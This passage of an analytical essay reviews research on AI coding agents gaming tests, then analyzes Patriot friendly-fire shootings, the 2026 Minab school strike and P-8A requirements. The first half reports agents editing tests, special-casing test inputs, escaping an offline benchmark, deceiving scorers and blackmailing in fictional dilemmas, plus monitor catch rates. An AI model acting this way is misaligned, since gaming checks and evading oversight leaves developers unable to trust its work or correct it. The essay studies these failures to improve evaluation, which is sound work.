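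Zhong and colleagues found four methods that agents used to pass the tests without doing the task. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined how values are compared, as o3 had done for METR, or wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. Some wrote programs that counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time, which satisfies two contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

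In one comparison, agents could repair their work repeatedly, submitting up to ten times and learning after each attempt which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, this feedback raised the pass rate on the original bug fixes from 80 to 83 percent and the gaming rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33 to 38 percent. A developer who saw only the passes could not have told the genuine solutions from the superficial ones.

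### Held-out tests

If an agent fits its program to the tests it can see, an obvious remedy is to keep other tests back. Zhao and colleagues built 30 large programming tasks with two suites each. The visible suite checks each feature separately. For a database, for example, it checks whether the program can join two tables, and whether it can group rows. The held-out suite combines features in single queries, as real users would, but adds no requirement that the written task doesn't already contain. They write s_val and s_test for the shares of visible and held-out tests that a program c passes, and define the gap as

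Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests differed sharply. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

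Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of the search, and longer repair never closed it. For two of the three search strategies, the typical gap grew late in the run. The researchers suspect that agents were adding a fix for each failing test without improving the structure the features shared.

The benchmark's paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent plainly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. But a programmer who honestly builds ten features and fails to make them work together would have a gap too. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests that the benchmark partly measures lack of skill. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because the visible tests overstate the program's quality either way.

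In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard contest problems. Held-out tests improved the detection of gaming only minimally, while a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Contest problems are short, which may leave less room for features that work separately but fail together.

Held-out tests also have to stay hidden. According to Rogero, METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Even without an exploit, a developer who rejects every repair that fails a held-out test and tries again will end up with better repairs than before, but the held-out pass rate will always be 100 percent, so he can no longer use it to measure how many repairs are superficial.

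### Stricter tests and clearer instructions

Developers can also make the tests harder to tamper with. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, Claude Opus 4.1 could no longer use its main method of gaming them, but agents could still write code that recognized a test. Hiding the tests cut gaming to nearly zero, partly because an agent can't match a false answer it can't see. With the tests hidden, the agents also solved fewer of the original problems.

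Rogero reports general agreement that environments with fewer loopholes reduce gaming, but also reports that agents often escalate when a loophole is closed. For example, when the developers of Qwen's coding model blocked certain commands for accessing GitHub, where agents could find existing solutions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In the worst known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working offline on a security benchmark escaped and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

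METR found that instructions did almost nothing to prevent gaming, but in ImpossibleBench they sometimes worked very well. The loosest wording told agents to pass all the tests and not to modify them. When the tests contradicted the written task, agents could not obey this wording and also do the task, so some of the gaming came from following instructions. The strictest wording told agents to stop if a test contradicted the task and to explain the problem. On short problems, this wording cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. It worked less well for o3, which still gamed a third of the tasks. On the large bug fixes, a stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

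On the large tasks, the researchers reduced gaming by letting agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. METR's instructions may have failed because they forbade gaming without giving o3 anything else to do when it got stuck.

All of these instructions concern tricks that their writer more or less expected. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable loopholes in realistic tasks to study whether prompts can also prevent exploits that their writers didn't anticipate.

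### Independent review

A reviewer can check the agent's transcripts for signs that it gamed the tests. The reviewer is usually another language model, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. In ImpossibleBench, language-model reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the gaming on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the large ones, where review matters most.

METR compared two ways of finding gaming in runs of an older Claude model. Its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and a language model monitor read the transcripts. The staff found three cases and the monitor found four. They had two cases in common, so they found five in total. If the two methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. These numbers are very small, but any tester with two separate reviews can make the same calculation.

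Government evaluators are similarly cautious about their own counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI measures this with an automated monitor and calls its results lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case that its software flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the software missed.

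Rejecting an agent's trick for passing the tests doesn't necessarily stop other agents from using it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent gamed the tests in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those who saw that a teammate's trick had succeeded, 94 percent gamed the tests too. Most agents copied a trick even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 percent gamed the tests after an AI reviewer had rejected the trick. Vaid's results suggest that a reviewer should remove rejected work from the shared record, because agents can learn the method from it even when it carries a warning.

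METR warns that penalizing a model in training whenever the monitor catches it gaming the scoring function also rewards gaming that the monitor can't see. It recommends using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring function.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to a test when developers train against it. Anthropic had a set of fictional dilemmas where a model could protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong action in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material and tested them again.

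| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, and adding the reasons for that behavior helped much more. Training on advice was the most efficient, although the model faced no dilemma and took no action in those conversations. Claude drafted an answer for a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why.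 Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

The table covers only the test. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score but brought no improvement on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an audit of overall misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The researchers call direct training on the test risky because it hides misbehavior without reducing it much.

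Training on material even less like the test also helped. After a model was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

One company ran these experiments on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the audits cover a limited range of behavior. The dilemmas also pose a different problem from gaming a test suite. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game training tasks that reward gaming.

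The two problems may be connected. Rogero summarizes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to game their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a tester who only chatted with the model would have thought the behavior was gone.

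Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable worked better. A model that games a task after being told this isn't disobeying, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this helps, that it has known gaps, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defenses. This approach also doesn't fix the faulty tests.

### The low rates of late 2026

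Some recent models rarely game their tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

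All 20 models faced the same scenarios, and some of the most capable had the lowest rates of cheating, so using a capable model doesn't have to mean accepting a high rate. Newer versions also tend to cheat less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

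The exact rates are uncertain. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Keeping the scenarios private doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones, and Kutasov's results show that such training can lower a score substantially without changing much elsewhere. Rogero cites evidence that models that no longer game standard tasks may start again on harder versions, as the formula would predict when g falls.

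A model that rarely games tests visibly can also have a strong tendency to please the scorer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested o3 at four stages of its capabilities training, before any safety training. They gave the model beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, and observed what it did when those preferences conflicted. By Rogero's account, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. This suggests that developers are working against a pressure that their own training creates, and that they can't assume the model after GPT-6.2 Astra will also have a low rate of gaming. It doesn't show that Astra's low rate is misleading, because o3 is an older model and was tested without safety training.

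### Repairs to weapon software

A weapon with fixed software doesn't game its tests, because it has no score to raise. Selection for passing tests happens earlier, while engineers are still changing the software, and it doesn't require a system that understands tests. Rogero cites image classifiers trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. The classifiers learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, which worked well until they had to classify unfamiliar scans.

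Suppose a falsifier discovers that a drone fires on a tractor in heavy rain. The engineers can teach the drone's classifier to tell tractors from armored vehicles, or they can make the drone more cautious whenever it rains. Either change removes the counterexample. If they only made it more cautious in rain, a good falsifier may then find that it still fires on the tractor in fog, which a fixed test suite could not do. But a falsifier can't expose a repair that depends on a flaw in the simulator or the formula. If every simulated tractor has the same exhaust plume, a classifier that looks for the plume will pass in simulation and fail on real tractors without it.

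Spurious counterexamples make this worse. When a falsifier reports a crash that no driver could have avoided, no genuine repair exists, so g is zero and the engineers are in the same position as an agent in ImpossibleBench. If their contract requires them to clear every counterexample, they can comply only by making a superficial repair. They need a way to report that the formula is wrong, like the phrase that let GPT-5 call for a human.

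If the contractor uses a coding agent for 500 repairs and it games 0.8 percent of them, the lowest measured rate in the tracker, about four will be superficial. The chance that none is superficial would be less than 2 percent. A reviewer would have to find those four among 500 repairs that all passed the tests.

Held-out tests are harder to apply to weapons. In programming, the written task determines the right answer to each held-out test. For an unintended engagement, officers who haven't seen the formula would have to rule on a sample of runs that it passed. Once engineers began repairing the weapon to satisfy those rulings, the sample would no longer work as a held-out test.

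None of the experiments described here repaired a controller or a weapon against a falsifier, so expecting the same selection there relies on analogy. SpecBench comes closest, because its agents revised their programs over many rounds against a fixed set of checks. A direct test could use its method. Engineers would repair a simulated weapon until the falsifier found no more violations, and a panel would judge a fresh sample of engagements after each round. If the share that passed the formula kept rising while the share that the panel accepted did not, the repairs would be fitting the formula.

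## The Patriot shootings of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement, and the Tornado matched the software's description of a hostile missile. When the rule or the target data contains an error, people and machines can carry out every step correctly and still attack the wrong thing.

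### How a Tornado matched the description of a missile

Patriot is a ground-based air defense system. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

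The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base and was at about 18,000 feet. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly toward them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

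The Board found that the software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Simplified, the rule was

hostile(x) if profile(x) is in P, and x does not reply

where P is the set of flight profiles that count as those of an anti-radiation missile. The ministry's summary gives no figures for P, but it does explain why the set was so large. The programmers had based it on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so P was roughly a union:

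P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

with one set for each type of missile. Each added type makes P larger. If one missile dives at 700 meters per second and another glides at 250 (invented figures), a rule that covers both has to accept some objects that move at the speed of a jet. A union makes sense for a weapon that may have to fight anywhere, because a crew that misses a real anti-radiation missile may die. But over Kuwait it also took in a Tornado on its way home.

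The Board wanted "much tauter" criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was thought to have. Such criteria would miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. A narrower fix that excluded only the Tornado's descent would have corrected that one case but left other aircraft at risk.

The rule used movement and silence as proxies for hostility, and silence was a particularly poor one. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If transponders had failed on 5 percent of flights (again, an invented figure), about 2,050 of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties flown in 30 days would have been silent. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same period, so silent friendly flights would have outnumbered those missiles by more than 200 to one.

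Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so almost any aircraft was American or British. Most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, so the absence of Iraqi flights also made an attack with one unlikely, although a crew could hardly have relied on this so early in the war.

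The rules for Patriot's automatic mode also came from a different setting. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on air defense for more than 35 years, recalls asking a contractor's engineer where the rules had originated. The engineer said his company had adapted them from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use its automatic mode. Units began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

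The Tornado's pilot was flying a normal approach, and nobody had optimized anything against the Patriot criteria. In machine learning terms, this was misspecification without specification gaming. The proxy failed because the Army used it where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

### Faults outside the criteria

The Board also found faults in equipment, training and planning, including several whose correction alone might have saved the aircraft.

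| Fault | How it contributed |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power, without the crew knowing | An encrypted reply would have prevented the classification and the attack |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for unencrypted IFF | It had no second way to recognize a friendly aircraft |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture |
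| Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed |
| Planners had not allowed for Patriot positions when they wrote the return procedures | The Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route |

US investigators put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command, the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the wide classification criteria among the contributing factors.

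Both descriptions fit the facts, but they lead to different repairs. Even if the transponder is fixed, the next aircraft that descends toward a battery with a dead transponder will still match the criteria for a missile. The criteria and the rules of engagement worked as written, so an inspector looking for broken parts or disobeyed orders would have found nothing wrong with them.

### The Navy F/A-18

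On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. This time the evidence is less clear about whether everyone followed the rules.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to check a target again. By Hawley's account, when a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, the tactical director at the battalion's command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director had either forgotten that they were in automatic mode or never known it.

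According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the matching reports made them "increasingly confident". NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status. The investigators' public summary did not specify how.

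Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Two batteries that each wrongly report a missile once in a thousand flights would both be wrong once in a million flights if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong once in a thousand if the errors had a shared cause.

The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command said that they tracked the F/A-18 and the system misclassified it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no object, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. A tester would need an aircraft that resembles a missile to reproduce the first error, and several radars interfering with one another to reproduce the second.

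A complete trace might have settled the question, but there isn't one. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, Riggs (2004), who had spent time with the battalion during the war, reports that none of its electronic data recorders were working. His sources also described a battery about 100 miles farther south, where White's wingman also appeared on the screen as a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to check the flight data, and the second F/A-18 survived. The battery that fired at White could have called up the same data, which would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile.

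### Whether tests could have exposed the error

A test that used Patriot's own criteria as its oracle would have passed the Tornado engagement. The software labeled the aircraft a missile, the crew fired on that basis, and the oracle would have applied the same label. Likewise, the hypothetical System C got a perfect test record because its own classifier supplied the labels.

But a better oracle was easy to write. In a simulator or on a test range, the tester knows which aircraft are friendly, so she can require that

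G ( fire(x) → not friendly(x) )

Applying this formula doesn't require interpreting a commander's wishes. Creating the conditions under which the weapon violates it is much harder. For the Tornado, those conditions were a silent transponder, a descent toward the battery, a crew cut off from the wider air picture, and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

Ordinary trials would probably have missed this combination. There were two shootings in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. If every flight carried the same risk, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 5 percent chance of producing at least one shooting, and testers would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance. A falsifier could have found the combination much faster by switching off a transponder and steering the aircraft toward the battery, but only if the simulator's designers had included transponder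 failure.

Testers could also have learned more by counting wrong classifications instead of shootings. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Before the invasion, a contractor's employee ran into a Patriot operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" because the missile on the screen was a Navy F/A-18. The training equipment had a gap here too, because the contractor's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks.

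Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the information did not reach operator training or tactics. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A Patriot unit in Jordan also saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

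The strongest reason to doubt that a better failure specification would have prevented the shootings is that the tests had already revealed the kind of error that killed three people. The Army lacked a rule about what had to happen next, for example that no unit could use automatic mode among friendly aircraft until developers had fixed the problem or crews had trained for it.

Crew training came closer to Goodhart's law. The Army measured crews' readiness for combat by how well they performed routine drills. Crews became good at the drills and believed they were ready, but they had little practice with ambiguous tracks. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

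### Changes since 2003

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more control for Patriot operators.

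The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this setting on, the system fires only if an operator explicitly consents. A tester can write this rule as G (fire(x) → consent(x)) and check it from a log of button presses. The setting should prevent a repeat of what Hawley believes happened to the F/A-18, where an order to prepare became an order to fire. It would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the wrong label on their screen and decided to fire, and consent given by mistake still satisfies the formula.

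Trainers now use cases like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. That year, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in three earlier tests.

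Friendly fire also happens with systems other than Patriot. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, as Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Other reports say about 120 children died.

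Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline overstates his evidence. He summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review cited several problems: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Калинин (2026) retells the same investigation for a Ukrainian news site in *Провал разведки и технологий*, so his article does not independently confirm Erfan's.

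Some reports suggest that someone in the Pentagon knew the information was out of date. According to Звезда's *Bloomberg*, a summary by a Russian military television channel, a Pentagon analyst had noted changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, also describes a warning about inaccurate data before the strike. If these reports are right, Minab resembles the false tracks in Jordan, where one part of the military had information that another part needed. Both outlets are Russian and have reason to publicize an American failure, but they are relaying American reporting.

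AI's role in the Minab strike is unclear. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This does not establish that either system proposed the school as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

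Palantir's denial and the officials' reported criticism could both be true. Software that correctly copies an outdated record has no fault in the usual engineering sense, but people can still rely on it too much. In September, witnesses before Congress raised a related concern, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

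The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the results on July 13. The Pentagon still had not released the review as of September 20, according to Erfan. Until it publishes its findings, nobody outside the government can say how much each reported problem contributed, or whether anyone broke a targeting rule.

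### Was the strike an unintended engagement?

Planners may have selected the school building because they believed it was a military site, and the missiles may have hit the building that was selected. Public reports are consistent with this, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. If so, the strike was not a failure of autonomy, because a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people does not pick its own target. It is still a good test of the Pentagon's definition, which depends on what commanders or operators intended to attack.

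The attackers in the Minab strike can be interpreted as intending to attack whatever object they selected, or as intending to attack a certain kind of object, such as a building in military use. A school is not that kind of object.

| | Intent covers the selected object | Intent covers the kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| What a test must record | The selected coordinates or track, and the point of impact | The same, plus the reason for the selection and the true state of the target |
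| The school, under these assumptions | Intended target | Unintended target |
| The Tornado | Intended target | Unintended target |
| A house hit by a missile that drifts off course | Unintended target | Unintended target |

The Tornado shooting is a problem for the first reading. The Patriot crew selected a track and hit the object that produced it, so under this reading they attacked their intended target. Hardly anyone would accept that description, because the crew wanted to destroy a missile. Someone who defends the first reading for Minab has to explain why a false belief about an object's use matters less than a false belief about what the object is. They could answer that a building stays the same building when its occupants change, whereas the Tornado was never a missile. That difference is real but doesn't seem relevant to what a commander wants to attack.

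The first reading does have the practical advantage of separating weapon errors from intelligence errors. If a test counts every strike based on false information as a weapon failure, engineers may spend months examining a missile that flew where it was aimed. Under the second reading, a strike on an empty barracks that the commander believed was full might also count as unintended, depending on how she described the target.

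Even under the first reading, the strike could be an unintended engagement because of the people inside, since the definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. The result depends on where the tester gets her data. If she calculates expected harm from the planners' file, and the file describes a military site, she counts no children and the strike passes. If she counts the occupants in the simulated world, the strike fails under almost any limit on expected harm.

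A test record could avoid choosing between the readings by storing two results, one for whether the weapon hit the selected object and one for whether the reason for selecting it was true at the time of firing:

G ( fire(x) → selected(x) )

G ( fire(x) → reason(x) is true )

Under the same assumptions, the Minab strike passes the first formula and fails the second. To check the second formula, whoever chooses the target would have to write down the reason at the time, in terms that a simulator can check, such as "military forces use this building". The tester would also have to make the target file differ from the simulated world in some runs, for example by turning a barracks into a school after the date of the last satellite image. If the scenario's designer copies the file into the simulator as the truth, a strike can never fail the second formula.

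Outside a simulator, nobody has a complete record of the truth, so commanders need a proxy. One that software could enforce is a limit on the age of the information:

G ( fire(x) → time since last check of x ≤ Δ )

A limit of this kind might catch a target file that nobody had updated for years. But someone still has to choose Δ, and a short limit could block strikes on valid targets when analysts are scarce. An analyst under pressure to produce targets could also satisfy the rule by opening a new image and resetting the date without looking closely for changes.

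## A patrol aircraft and a submarine judged against their written requirements

The US military writes its requirements for a weapon years before anyone can fly or fire it. The requirements document sets thresholds for range, reliability and other characteristics. The most important characteristics are called key performance parameters (KPPs). Those in the second tier, called key system attributes, also have thresholds. Checking a threshold is usually simple. If the document requires an aircraft to carry its weapons 1,200 miles, testers load it, fly it and measure the distance.

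In an operational test, typical users try the weapon under realistic conditions, and testers judge it by whether the mission succeeds. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that operational testing normally comes before full-rate production, while developmental testing starts earlier and gives engineers feedback on the design. Missions can include demands that the requirements leave out, so an operational test can expose a gap between the mission and the requirements, much as held-out tests do for coding agents.

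The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these trials and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. He judges whether a weapon is "effective", meaning that it can carry out its missions, and "suitable", meaning roughly that troops can keep it working. His office's records include a patrol aircraft that could meet every key threshold and still be unable to do its job (a false pass). They also include a submarine that missed some thresholds but was a good replacement for the older class (a false fail).

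### The P-8A Poseidon

The P-8A is a modified Boeing 737 that the US Navy bought to replace the P-3C Orion, mainly for hunting submarines. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief tester, used it as an example of bad requirements in the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report*. He had found that the aircraft could comply with every KPP and key system attribute and still fall significantly short in its missions. In an extreme case, he wrote, the contractor could deliver an aircraft with "no mission capability whatsoever." It would have to be reliable, have radios and self-protection equipment, and carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating devices that listen for submarines) over the specified distances, but it would not have to find or sink a submarine.

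Gilmore described two kinds of faulty requirement. Some set technical parameters that don't measure success in a mission, as the P-8A's did. Others cover only specific conditions, although the military will certainly use the weapon in different ones. People often write narrow requirements because they worry that an open list of conditions would make the test unmanageable.

A narrow requirement can cause a false pass and a false fail at the same time. In an example with invented numbers, a document requires an aircraft to detect at least 80 percent of noisy submarines in calm water, but 70 percent of actual patrols involve quiet submarines in rough water.

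| Aircraft | Detects in easy conditions | Detects in hard conditions | Result against the requirement | Detects on real patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85% | 20% | Pass | 39.5% |
| Y | 75% | 60% | Fail | 64.5% |

The last column is the weighted average 0.3 × easy + 0.7 × hard. X meets the requirement and Y fails it, although Y would find far more submarines. In Skalse's terms, the written score and the true score are a hackable pair. A developer who traded performance in hard conditions for performance in easy ones would move the design from Y toward X.

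The Navy ran the P-8A's main operational test from September 2012 to March 2013, with 93 missions and 561 flight hours. Some flights took place during fleet exercises in Guam, Britain and Japan. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* gives the results.

| What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of time the aircraft was available | Above the required 60% |
| On-time takeoffs | 93.6% |
| Missions aborted in the air | 1.6% |
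| Range without refueling | More than 4,000 nautical miles |
| Searching a small area after a tip about a submarine's location | Effective, similar to the P-3C |
| Listening for submarines over a broad area | No equivalent of the P-3C's system |
| Finding and tracking ships | Effective |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Not effective |

The P-8A did well on everything in the first four rows, which are measurements that fit easily into a requirements document. Its problems appeared in the missions, where DOT&E found that its ability to search for submarines was "only a small fraction" of what most Navy operational plans needed. It also had trouble with evasive submarines, partly because of limits in its torpedoes.

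The Pentagon authorized higher production of the P-8A on January 3, 2014, before the annual test report came out. Later that month, Representative Jackie Speier asked Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, why. *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* reports that Kendall called the test report "factually correct" but said it ignored the plan to field local submarine hunting first and add wide-area search later. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said after a flight that the P-8A was exceeding its key performance parameters "by a wide margin."

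Harris's praise doesn't contradict Gilmore, who had warned that an aircraft could do that and still fall short. Kendall makes the better defense that a weapon delivered in stages will lack some abilities at first, so a tester who measures it against the final plan will find it deficient. But staged delivery doesn't excuse the thresholds, because a plan that begins with local submarine hunting could have included a threshold for finding a submarine in a small area.

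The P-8A also differs from cases of specification gaming in machine learning. Gilmore thought an empty airliner with radios could meet the KPPs, but Boeing did not deliver one. Its engineers knew what the aircraft was for, and the Navy would have noticed if it had no working sonar equipment. Adding that equipment would not have raised the threshold scores, so an automated design process that maximized them could have left it out. People often make up for a poor specification without being told to, so a requirement that has worked well enough with human contractors may not be safe to give to an optimizer.

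By 2018 the Navy had fixed many of the problems. According to DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft (MMA)*, new software corrected 28 known deficiencies, and the aircraft could now refuel in the air and make better use of its anti-ship missiles. Reconnaissance remained limited. The Navy had not finished testing the wide-area search system, because no submarine was available to act as the target. DOT&E then took the aircraft off its oversight list but continued to oversee the search system as a separate program.

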